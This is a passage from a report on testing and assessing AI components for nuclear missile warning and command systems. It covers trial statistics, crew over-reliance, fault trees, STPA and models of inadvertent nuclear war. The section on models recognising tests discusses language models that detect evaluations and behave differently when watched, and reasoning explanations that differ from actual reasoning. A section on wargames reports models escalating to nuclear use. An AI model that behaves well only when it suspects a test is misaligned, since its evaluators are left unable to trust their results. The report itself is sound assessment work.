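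*n* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

If results from versions of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 194 independent ones, and a run with no failures puts an upper bound of about 1.5 per cent on the failure probability instead of 0.1 per cent. If every version of a scenario always gave the same result, the trials would be equivalent to 100 independent ones.

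*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, uses about 380,000 answers from only 151 scenarios. The researchers varied the scenarios by changing the country and adding sentences. Because answers within a scenario are correlated, their analysis treats the scenario as the unit and gives each one equal weight. A contractor who reports 380,000 successful trials should have to say how many different situations they cover.

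More independent trials would still leave the question of whether they represent real attacks. Suppose that 2 per cent of possible attacks would use a missile or a route that the simulator does not include. Even if clean trials bound the failure rate at 0.1 per cent for the rest, the component could miss every attack of the unfamiliar kind. The overall bound is then

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.021

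or about 2.1 per cent, which is 21 times higher. Running a million more trials on the same simulator would barely reduce it. The testers would do better to spend the money on a second simulator, built by people who had no part in the first, or on recordings of real test launches. Nobody knows the 2 per cent figure in practice, so an assessor should try several values and report how much the answer changes.

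### Trials with the crew

An accurate component makes too few errors in a short trial for testers to measure the crew's over-reliance on it, so they add errors by replacing correct labels with wrong ones. Replacing labels at random would produce mistakes too easy to spot, such as a bright, climbing missile labelled "debris". It is better to reuse mistakes the component made in earlier tests, with their original confidence scores.

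Estimating an over-reliance rate to within about 10 percentage points takes around 100 planted wrong labels. If half the labels were wrong, the trial would need only 200 tracks, but the crew would soon learn to distrust everything on the screen, and the trial would underestimate over-reliance. At a realistic rate of one error in 100, the trial needs 10,000 tracks, or about 56 hours of checking at 20 seconds a track. Thirty-three crews could share the work, each checking about 300 tracks and seeing around three errors.

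The first planted error in each session is the most informative. A crew that has just caught an error will probably check the next 50 labels more carefully than a crew in service, which may have worked for months without seeing one. Testers should report results for first errors separately. They should also report separate over-reliance and under-reliance rates for "attack" and "harmless" labels.

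**Controls.** Testers should randomly assign crews to work either with the component or with only the existing system, and give both groups the same tracks. They also need the component's results without a crew. If crews with the component take longer and do no better, the component has failed the trial, even if its own labels are excellent.

Crews should face the full load of 60 simultaneous tracks, first with 20 minutes to deal with them and then with five minutes. Some sessions should take place at the end of a night shift, and others should begin with a satellite out of service. Testers should vary these conditions separately where they can, because a bad result under all of them at once would not show which one caused it.

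**The number of crews.** Suppose crews pass on all 60 correct attack warnings in a test. The rule of three puts the chance of a rejected warning below about 5 per cent, but only if the 60 trials are independent. If six crews did ten trials each, and each crew always behaved the same way, the test would produce only six independent results, and the bound would be 39 per cent. Testing 60 crews once each is therefore much more informative than running 60 trials with the six best crews on the base.

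Real attack labels are so rare that an operator who sees one during a trial will assume it is part of the trial. This could bias the results in either direction. The operator may pass on the warning more readily because no bomber crew will start its engines, or check it more carefully because an examiner is watching.

Testers can measure part of this effect by planting errors in routine labels. Suppose the component also sorted harmless tracks into space launches and debris. The owners could tell crews that testers will plant wrong labels during the year, without saying when. If crews accepted 20 per cent of wrong labels in announced trials and 35 per cent in ordinary shifts, the announced trials would understate over-reliance in routine work. Testers would still not know the size of the gap for attack labels, and planting false attack labels in a live shift to measure it would risk repeating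 the alarm of November 1979.

### How Strategic Command measures its crews

The US military already measures crew performance at the other end of NC3, where crews receive a launch order. The method appears in U.S. Strategic Command's *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting* (2025), or Instruction 526-01. The command issued it in June 2020, and the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, published a partial release in 2025. Air Force Global Strike Command describes its instruction on testing intercontinental missiles as consistent with Instruction 526-01.

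Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, quotes the released text of the instruction, which defines the reliability of "command and control procedures" as the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message and do everything necessary to commit a nuclear weapon. The armed services must estimate how likely the message is to arrive and how likely the crew is to complete its actions within the time limit. That time runs from when the message is sent to when the weapon is released, so it covers decoding, authentication and the coded locks on the weapons. Under the instruction, flight tests should begin with an exercise message where feasible.

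Several of the instruction's rules would suit the track-screening component. Each test database must list results in chronological order and explain every failure and exclusion in enough detail for a reader to reproduce the final figures. Over the long term, the weapons the services test should be a true random sample of those in the field. The instruction also separates the first round of testing, which estimates how reliable a weapon system is, from later rounds, which look for a fall in reliability since the previous year.

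Detecting a fall in reliability can take many tests. If reliability dropped from 95 to 90 per cent, testers would need roughly 150 trials for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive. These figures are illustrative, because the released text omits the thresholds and confidence levels that Strategic Command uses.

The rules for assessing command procedures are looser than those for the weapons. Each service chooses how to calculate the procedures' reliability, subject to Strategic Command's approval, and may use a cumulative figure, a moving average or a weighted one. A cumulative figure can hide a serious recent decline. If a service ran 100 tests a year for five years, with no failures until ten in the last year, the cumulative figure would be 98 per cent, the three-year average about 97 and the latest year's figure 90.

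The services report the result to "identify deficiencies and/or trends", but they do not include it in weapon system reliability, the probability that a warhead detonates at its target, leaving aside enemy action. In Hayes's example, a missile has a reliability of 0.90 and its crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it, so the chance that both succeed is 0.765. Separate figures are useful for finding what to repair, but a planner who used only the 0.90 would overestimate the chance of success.

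The definition also covers only failures to carry out a valid order, not cases where a crew acts on an invalid one. The equivalent for a warning crew would be to measure missed attacks but not false alarms.

The instruction grades the radio link between airborne command posts and missile launch sites on its connectivity over 12 months. At least 99 per cent is satisfactory, and less than 96 per cent is unacceptable. Hayes finds no rule for how a poor grade should change the estimate of crew reliability.

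He also finds no measures designed for AI. He would add detection accuracy, rates of false positives and false negatives, resistance to deceptive inputs, and the time people need to work with the system. He acknowledges that Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since 2020. The omission is less surprising for missile warning, because the instruction's timeline starts after the president gives an order. But if an AI component routed or decoded that order, its errors would affect the overall probability, with no requirement to test the component separately.

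Hayes also revives an objection that Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, made in 1987. Carter argued that no single probability could describe how well a command system would stay connected during a nuclear attack, because links would repeatedly fail and recover. Crews in a war would also improvise rather than follow the procedures used in peacetime tests. Hayes concludes that precise figures may make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons by creating an illusion of control, but offers no direct evidence of that effect. Carter's objection is a strong reason not to use the figures to forecast wartime performance, but failures in peacetime tests are still worth knowing about.

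### Language models in simulated crises

Testing a language model as an adviser is harder, because the questions put to it may have no agreed answer. Some researchers have instead put models in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

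On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000, with a limited nuclear strike at 450, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

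The study became known for finding "tactical nuclear use" in 95 per cent of games (20 of 21). A game counted if either side took an action that scored 450 or more. But two of the actions above 450 are threats, to attack cities (850) and to launch a final strike (950), so the count may include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. The paper also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, which could mean only that they announced nuclear weapons were under consideration. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* uses the figure for both launched strikes and signalling.

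In 76 per cent of games, at least one side reached 850 or above. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and the game's random accidents raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

The rules help explain these results. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games and could only make an action more forceful. In one scenario, both players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready, so a model that escalated there was following its instructions.

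GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Even so, an assessor who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have judged it far more cautious than it was in games with a deadline.

### What the games can say about reliability

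Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all the findings. Even if the games were independent, 20 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate from about 76 to nearly 100 per cent. More games would narrow that range, but they would measure only how these models play this game, and newer versions have since replaced the models.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating wargames played between AI models as evidence about human crises. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, while games between models provide data about models. They suspect that the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy has much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a war. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

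League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, offer a different explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They simulated a crisis between "Red" and "Blue" in which the AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers gave Red the explicit objective of settling a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran three versions of the game a few times each, so they cannot say whether the objective, the free choice of moves or something else explains why their results differed from Payne's.

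Running one model many times does not remove its bias, because every copy shares it. Researchers can measure a model's habits precisely over a thousand games without learning whether those habits are right. To find the bias, they have to compare the model with something outside it, such as human players, historical cases or a mathematical solution to the game.

The main difficulty for an assessor is that reliability has to be judged for a specific job. A model that summarises intelligence for a conference does not decide whether to launch. Assessors should test it on documents with known contents and count the important facts it omits, invents or distorts. A game in which the same model plays a president might reveal a tendency to favour force, which could affect how it ranks options, but the game would provide very little evidence about whether its summaries are accurate.

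Other studies have tested whether a model gives the same advice twice, which is one part of reliability. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models every question five times, with the possible answers in random order. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Most of those GLM answers recommended threats. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

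Some of the variation is deliberate, because the researchers used a setting that makes the models' choices partly random. Advice may also reasonably differ between countries. But if an official can get two different recommendations by asking the same question twice, a single answer is poor evidence of what the model will usually advise.

Small changes in the instructions can matter just as much. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a game in which one side had nuclear weapons and the other could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention casualties or morality. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of English runs but only 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When its side was already winning, the English rate was 40 per cent. Telling the model to do all its analysis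 in English raised that to 93 per cent.

Each condition had only 30 runs, and several other models launched nearly every time regardless of language. The result for Claude is still a good reason to test an adviser with the exact instructions, language and settings its users will have, and to repeat the tests when any of these changes.

### When a model recognises a test

A language model can detect signs that it is in a test or a game, and may answer differently as a result. Touchent reports that several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part once the prompt presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Some of the models' reasoning in Payne's games also mentions the set-up, as when Claude justified one escalation by writing that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".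 Neither study measured how much recognising a game changed the models' choices, and the refusals may reflect a rule about the topic more than a belief that the question was real.

Models can also recognise the historical events a test is based on. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A test based on the Cuban missile crisis might similarly measure a model's recall of what happened in 1962.

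A model's ability to recognise tests also weakens the statistical evidence. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 per cent of them. Of 3,000 trials without a failure, only about 300 would be evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions would be 1 per cent instead of 0.1. Testers would not know which 300 they were. Reading the model's explanations would help only partly, because they sometimes differ from its actual reasoning.

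Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it pairs of tasks that differ only in their signs of a test, such as fictional country names or the word "scenario". A large difference between the answers would be a reason to stop, but a small difference would be weaker evidence, since the model may have recognised both tasks as tests. Silent running, in which the model summarises the staff's actual working documents but nobody acts on the summaries, is closer to real use. But those documents come from ordinary days, and a file full of reports about an imminent nuclear attack would look like an exercise to a model for the same reason it would to a crew.

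## Combining the evidence into an estimate for the whole system

Testing gives the assessor separate figures for how often the component mislabels a track, how often crews accept the wrong label and how often another sensor appears to confirm it. The owners need to know how often the whole system would pass a false warning to the country's leaders and how often it would fail to pass on a true one. Safety engineers have four established methods that help derive these rates from the separate figures.

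| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Use in missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event tree | A starting event and the chance of each later step | The rate of each possible outcome | Following an ambiguous track from satellite to leaders |
| Fault tree | An unwanted outcome and the failures that could cause it | The combinations of failures that are enough to cause it, and its probability | Finding shared parts and routes that bypass the crew |
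| Human reliability analysis | Tasks, working conditions, trial results and expert judgement | The chance that people make each error | Supplying the crew's figures for either tree |
| Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Losses to prevent, and a map of who or what controls what | Unsafe actions, their causes and safety requirements | Finding design flaws, even where no figures exist |

### Event trees and fault trees

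An event tree starts with an event, such as an ambiguous infrared track, and branches at each later step. The component labels the track "attack" or "harmless", the crew accepts or rejects the label, and the radar either confirms the warning or doesn't. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of reaching its end.

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted outcome, such as "a false warning reaches the leaders". Its branches meet at gates. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all the failures below it occur, while an OR gate does so if any one of them occurs. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate. At an OR gate, small probabilities roughly add.

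The tree also shows which small sets of failures are enough to cause the outcome. In the warning system these might include:

- a wrong label, a crew that accepts it and a false confirmation by radar;
- a fault in a computer that handles both sensors' data, and a crew that accepts the result;
- a faulty device that puts false missile counts into outgoing messages, as in June 1980.

The faulty device bypasses both the component and the crew.

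The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Jackson and colleagues warn that such methods assume analysts can specify in advance how a system will fail, which makes them a poor fit for AI that does open-ended work. The objection is weaker for a component that can give only two labels, because an analyst can list its wrong outputs without knowing every cause. Error rates measured in tests still apply only to similar conditions. A language model that summarises intelligence, by contrast, can go wrong in too many ways to draw as branches.

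A system's owner may also dislike the estimate. An early calculation at NASA gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). The result discouraged the agency from doing more such analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

### Estimating human error

Human reliability analysis breaks the crew's job into tasks and estimates the chance of each important error. Many versions start with a basic error rate and multiply it by factors for time pressure, fatigue, training and the quality of the display. If crews accepted 5 per cent of wrong labels on a good display, and a poor display made acceptance six times as likely, the estimate would be 30 per cent. A further factor of five for extreme stress would give 150 per cent, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds, instead of the probability, by the combined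 factor of 30 gives about 61 per cent.

The analyst must also allow for people influencing each other. If two operators each accepted 5 per cent of wrong labels independently, both would accept a given wrong label 0.25 per cent of the time. But an operator who has heard a colleague say "attack" is more likely to agree. A handbook for nuclear power plants by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann gives a rule for moderate dependence: a person whose usual error rate is *p* repeats a colleague's error with probability (1 + 6*p*)/7. That is about 19 per cent here, so both operators would accept a given wrong label 0.9 per cent of the time.

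Many of these figures come from expert judgement. *InSight-R* (2025), a study of reactor control rooms, criticises the usual way of identifying human errors as hard to reproduce, not transparent enough and weakly grounded in theory. Crew trials are a better source where they exist, but the analyst still has to judge how much worse the crew would do in a real crisis.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

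Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who developed STPA, argues that the older methods miss accidents in which every part works as its makers intended. Her example in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs and software both met their requirements. The legs sent a normal burst of noise as they unfolded, and the software registered this as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still descending.

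STPA starts with the losses the owners want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then maps how people and machines control each other and what feedback they receive. For each control action, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) advises asking whether a hazard could arise if the action were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or too short. Finally, the analyst explains how each unsafe action could occur and changes the design to prevent it.

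In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used STPA to look for ways its system could launch an interceptor by accident. Leveson illustrates the kinds of problem the analysts found with a fictional system. In that system, the fire-control computer would enable a launch only if an operator had authorised it and at least one track was active. But operators could switch off all the rules that made old tracks inactive, and an accidental authorisation could then enable a launch with nothing to shoot at. The analysts also found that, for a short time after a switch from simulators to live interceptors, a command meant for a test could reach a live launch station.

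The track-screening component could have a similar flaw. It must label a track within ten seconds of the fifth satellite reading, but the list of announced launches might refresh only once a minute. A launch announced 30 seconds earlier could then get the label "attack" even though the component and the list both met their specifications. A fault tree would include this failure only if its author had thought of it.

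STPA is labour-intensive, and because it gives no probabilities, it can't show which of 50 scenarios is the most likely. An assessor can use it to find the routes to a false warning, then estimate their probabilities in a tree where suitable data exist. Leveson herself would keep AI out of NC3 altogether because she thinks nobody can provide adequate assurance that it will work, an objection that studying the controls around a model does not answer.

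### The estimate for the track-screening component

Suppose the satellites detect 100 ambiguous events a year. That is close to the American rate of possibly threatening detections in 1979 and early 1980. The component wrongly labels 1 per cent of the events "attack", and the crew accepts 5 per cent of these wrong labels. The radar then falsely confirms 0.1 per cent of the warnings the crew accepts. These rates are invented. A false warning reaches the leaders only if all three errors happen, so the expected number a year is

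100 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000 years. The next three rows of the table make the system worse one step at a time, with each change added to those above it. The last row removes the attack and the crew's check.

| Conditions | Calculation | False warnings a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.001 | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| Poor interface: crew accepts 30% | 100 × 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.001 | 0.0003 | 3,300 years |
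| Shared cause: radar falsely confirms 1.1% | 100 × 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.011 | 0.0033 | 300 years |
| Attack: component wrongly flags 20% | 100 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.011 | 0.066 | 15 years, if it lasted |
| No attack, and no crew check | 100 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.011 | 0.011 | 91 years |

The poor interface, the shared cause and the attack multiply the rate of false warnings by 6, 11 and 20 respectively. Together they make it 1,320 times as high, though none of them would look catastrophic in a separate test report. A week-long attack would have about a 1 in 800 chance of producing a false warning. The attacker could also choose a week when leaders were already expecting a nuclear strike.

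Removing the crew raises the rate from 0.0033 to 0.011. Even a crew that accepts 30 per cent of wrong labels therefore stops about 70 per cent of false warnings.

That benefit has a cost if the crew also rejects true warnings. If the component detects 99 per cent of attacks and the crew rejects 10 per cent of its correct warnings, the share that gets through falls to

0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891

so the system misses about 11 attacks in 100 instead of one. If the radar must also confirm each attack and does so 99 per cent of the time, the share falls to about 88 per cent. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, similarly treat a botched attempt to use nuclear weapons alongside accidental and mistaken use, because a government would want to avoid both.

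The two errors are easier to compare as yearly rates. Suppose the owners respond to the poor interface by training crews to be more sceptical. The crews go back to accepting 5 per cent of wrong labels, but they now reject 10 per cent of true warnings. False warnings fall by 0.00275 a year. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 each day, as assumed earlier, missed attacks rise by about 0.00036 a year. The training prevents between seven and eight false warnings for each extra missed attack, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack is less than about eight times as bad as a false warning. A better display might reduce both errors.

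### Which figures matter most

Halving any one of the four figures in the calculation halves the result. Some matter more than others only because they are more uncertain or easier to change.

The radar's figure could vary the most. If 10 per cent of the false satellite alarms had a cause that also affected the radar, it would falsely confirm about 10 per cent of them. That is 100 times the rate without any shared cause. Reliability engineers often describe this with a beta factor, the share of a part's failures that come from a cause it has in common with its backup. For a beta factor *β* and an independent error rate *q*, the chance of a false confirmation is

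*β* + (1 − *β*)*q*

With *β* at 1 per cent and *q* at 0.1 per cent, this gives the 1.1 per cent in the table. Making the radar itself ten times more reliable would cut the total only to 1.01 per cent. The owners would gain far more by running the two sensors on separate computers with different software.

*β* is harder to measure. By the rule of three, the owners would need about 300 false flags, none of them from a shared cause, to show that *β* was below 1 per cent. At one false flag a year, that would take 300 years. Engineers can instead trace the power supplies, software, clocks and staff that the two sensors share, but they can't be sure they have found everything.

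### Why multiplying can mislead

Each probability in a chain of steps has to describe the cases that get past the earlier steps. If the component classifies a strange reflection as a missile, the crew may well make the same mistake. The rate at which crews accept the component's errors would then be far too low if it was measured on errors that are easy to spot.

In the next example, the averages over all 100 events match the starting figures, but ten are much harder than the rest. They might happen during a large military exercise, when the sun is at a bad angle.

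| | 90 ordinary events | 10 difficult events | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component wrongly says "attack" | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Crew would accept the wrong label | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| Radar would falsely confirm it | 0.01% | 0.91% | 0.1% |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.00005 false warnings a year. Calculating the two groups separately and adding the results gives 0.0016, which is 32 times as high. Nearly all the risk comes from the ten difficult events.

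Leveson writes that engineers can safely combine figures for separate parts only if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as in the whole system, and have no feedback loops between them. A warning system could easily break all of these conditions. Radar operators who have heard about a satellite alarm may interpret a faint echo as a missile. If engineers retrain the component on labels that crews accepted, each wrong label they accepted makes the same mistake more likely.

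A Bayesian network can represent some of this. It is a diagram of causes and effects in which each probability depends on the factors leading into it, so the crew's error rate can rise with the difficulty of the track. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for these networks. A crew step that depends on five yes-or-no conditions needs 32 probabilities instead of one, and most would be guesses.

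The calculation also leaves out false warnings that bypass the component. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, point to peripheral systems, such as the simulators that staff use to test strategies. They admit that it is hard to trace how a break-in at such a system could lead to a nuclear launch. But if one of these systems sent the leaders a false warning once in 1,000 years, the total would rise from 0.00005 to 0.00105 a year, and the component would account for less than a twentieth of it.

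### A model of inadvertent nuclear war

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used a fault tree to estimate how often the United States or Russia might launch missiles because of a false warning. They assumed that false alarms occur at random, at a constant average rate. They gave each uncertain input a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time with different values from those ranges.

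| Input | Range in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Conferences about a possible attack | 43 to 255 a year | American figures for 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | The same figures |
| Chance that leaders launch on a false warning in a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | No known cases |
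| The same chance in calm times | 0 to 100%, weighted towards 0 | The Norwegian rocket of 1995 |

Their preprint gives an average risk of 2 per cent a year, with a median of 0.9 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of results run from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never launch on a false warning in calm times, the average falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the chance that leaders would launch, for which there is almost no evidence. For calm times, the model starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then updates on past cases. After *n* false warnings without a launch, this gives an average launch probability of 1/(*n* + 2). With 1995 as the only case, that is one in three. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, but also that the model may underestimate the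 total because it omits many possible failures.

The same method can make a better warning system look hardly any safer. Suppose 30 threat assessment conferences had taken place without escalating. The formula would give a 1 in 32 chance that the next one escalates. With only 15 past conferences, the chance would be 1 in 17, because there is less evidence that they end harmlessly. Halving the number of false alarms would therefore cut the estimated rate of escalation by only about 6 per cent. The full model shows a similar effect, which comes from the statistics rather than the warning system.

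The history of the period barely tests the result, because 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war would be surprising only if the yearly risk were above about 8 per cent. Martin Hellman, an engineer who has long argued for such studies, put the risk of deterrence failing from all causes at around 1 per cent a year. That is close to the model's median but covers far more routes to war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, a later paper by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, expanded the list of scenarios to 14.

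The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to resolve a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. Assuming that leaders would launch only in crises, the same change would reduce the median risk from 0.3 to 0.03 per cent. The size of the reduction depends on the assumptions, but the risk falls in both cases.

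Barrett and colleagues also describe a rule that weakens the protection a second sensor provides in a crisis. According to Bruce Blair, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the political situation, and positive signs from any two justified high confidence in an attack. In a crisis the intelligence was already positive, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough. NORAD could also count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. In the worked example, such a rule would raise the chance of false confirmation from 0.1 to 100 per cent. With the poor interface, the rate would be 0.3 false warnings a year, or about a 2.5 per cent chance of one during a 30-day crisis. Blair was writing about the Cold War, and the current rules are secret.

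*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) found that forecasters disagreed not only about probabilities but also about the most likely paths to escalation and how much the original crisis affects what follows. Averaging their estimates would hide this disagreement about how to structure the event tree.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. In these systems small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and each step follows the last too quickly for operators to work out what is happening. Perrow called these properties interactive complexity and tight coupling. Missile warning has both, especially when leaders plan to launch before enemy warheads land.

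Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley took a more hopeful view after studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electric power. They found organisations that did dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. In their account, known as high-reliability theory, safety comes from leaders who put it first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, and staff who are allowed to act on a problem without waiting for permission.

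In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the history to support high-reliability theory, but he found enough close calls to favour Perrow's theory instead. He also stressed that organisations have political reasons not to learn from mistakes, since an honest report may damage a career or a budget.

The false alarms of June 1980 offer evidence for both sides. They came from a message that was itself a safety measure, and NORAD's first repair failed. This is the kind of interaction Perrow and Sagan describe. But officers soon doubted the warnings, and NORAD changed the design afterwards. Leveson explains the absence of a disaster differently, arguing that engineers kept the systems simple and were very cautious about using software.

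Neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow's gives no date by which an accident must happen, so a long safe period doesn't disprove it. Defenders of high-reliability theory can always say that an organisation that had an accident was not reliable enough. Aircraft carriers are an imperfect comparison for nuclear warning, because their crews launch and recover aircraft every day and soon see the results of their mistakes, while warning crews never get that practice with real attacks.

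The dispute still affects how an assessor should count backups. In the worked example, adding a second reviewer could cut the acceptance of wrong labels from 5 to 0.25 per cent if both reviewers stayed careful and worked independently. If each relaxed because of the other and accepted 30 per cent of wrong labels, both would accept a wrong label 9 per cent of the time, more often than one careful reviewer would. High-reliability researchers would reply that good training prevents such slackness. Trials comparing one reviewer with two can test that claim for a particular crew.

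### When the model itself is wrong

*Probing the improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) points out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetical mistake. A very low estimate is therefore suspect if the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the estimate itself. The paper uses the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as its test, and concludes that the collider's risks were larger than the official estimates.

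Let *A* mean that the argument is sound and *X* that the accident happens. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*)*P*(not *A*)

In the worked example, the calculated chance of a false warning is 0.00005 a year. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the fault tree is badly wrong, and the true figure would then be 0.01, the overall chance is

0.99 × 0.00005 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00015

or three times the calculated figure. Two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that the tree is wrong. Making the component ten times more accurate would cut the calculated risk by 90 per cent but the overall risk by only about 30 per cent.

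The same doubt would only slightly raise the estimate for the system with a poor interface and a shared cause, from 0.0033 to just under 0.0034. An assessor can therefore treat a high estimate as a serious warning and a very low one as unproven. The 1 per cent is also a guess, and experts who have just built a model may be too confident in it. One way to find omissions is to ask another team to build its own tree without seeing the original, provided that the team does not start from the same list of known accidents.

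## Deciding on use, fallback and review

An estimate of the whole system's error rates is not enough to decide whether to use the component. Its owners can make one of four decisions, and before they see the test results, they should write down what evidence each one needs.

| Decision | Evidence for it | What happens to the track-screening component |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The upper bounds on both error rates are within the owners' limits, crews do better with it than with the old system, and they can still work without it | The crew sees its labels |
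| Accept for a narrower job | It stays within the limits only on some tracks, or only if it does less | It sorts tracks, or labels launches from well-known sites and shows "no assessment" for the rest |
| Keep outside NC3 | It is useful, but nobody can show that its errors are rare enough | Engineers use it to study old recordings |
| Withdraw | It exceeds the limits in service or in later tests, and engineers can't repair it | The crew goes back to the old system |

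A component can make no mistakes in a trial and still not qualify for acceptance, because the trial was too small. Suppose the owners will tolerate a miss rate of at most 2 per cent (this figure and the others in this section's examples are invented). By the rule of three, the component would need to face about 150 independent attacks without a miss to show that it meets the limit, and the trial set contained only 50. Until it has done so, the owners should accept at most the sorting version, which leaves every track visible to the crew. The component could still label tracks silently, which would provide evidence about false alarms.

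In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, justifies such strict requirements by arguing that no current simulation can capture the whole of NC3 in a real crisis. He adds that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle. Caution about adding an AI component, however, does not fix any faults already in the existing system.

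### Comparing it with the old system

Suppose the existing rule-based program misses 1 per cent of attacks and wrongly labels 4 per cent of harmless events as attacks. The new component misses 3 per cent of attacks but mislabels only 1 per cent of harmless events. On a trial set of 50 attacks and 950 harmless events, the new component would be about 99 per cent accurate and the old program about 96 per cent.

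With the same crew and radar as in the earlier estimate, the new component would cut false warnings from 0.0002 to 0.00005 a year. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 a day, it would also add about 0.00007 missed attacks a year. It would therefore prevent about two false warnings for each extra missed attack. Owners who consider a missed attack ten times as bad as a false warning should keep the old program, despite its lower accuracy, or ask for a lower alarm threshold and repeat the tests.

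The comparison should also include changes that nobody has tested yet. The old program may deal badly with a rival's next missile, and its spare parts may run out, but crews have had years to learn where it goes wrong. If the owners can afford it, they can run both programs for a year and study the tracks where the programs' results differ.

### Low-risk tools and high-risk decisions

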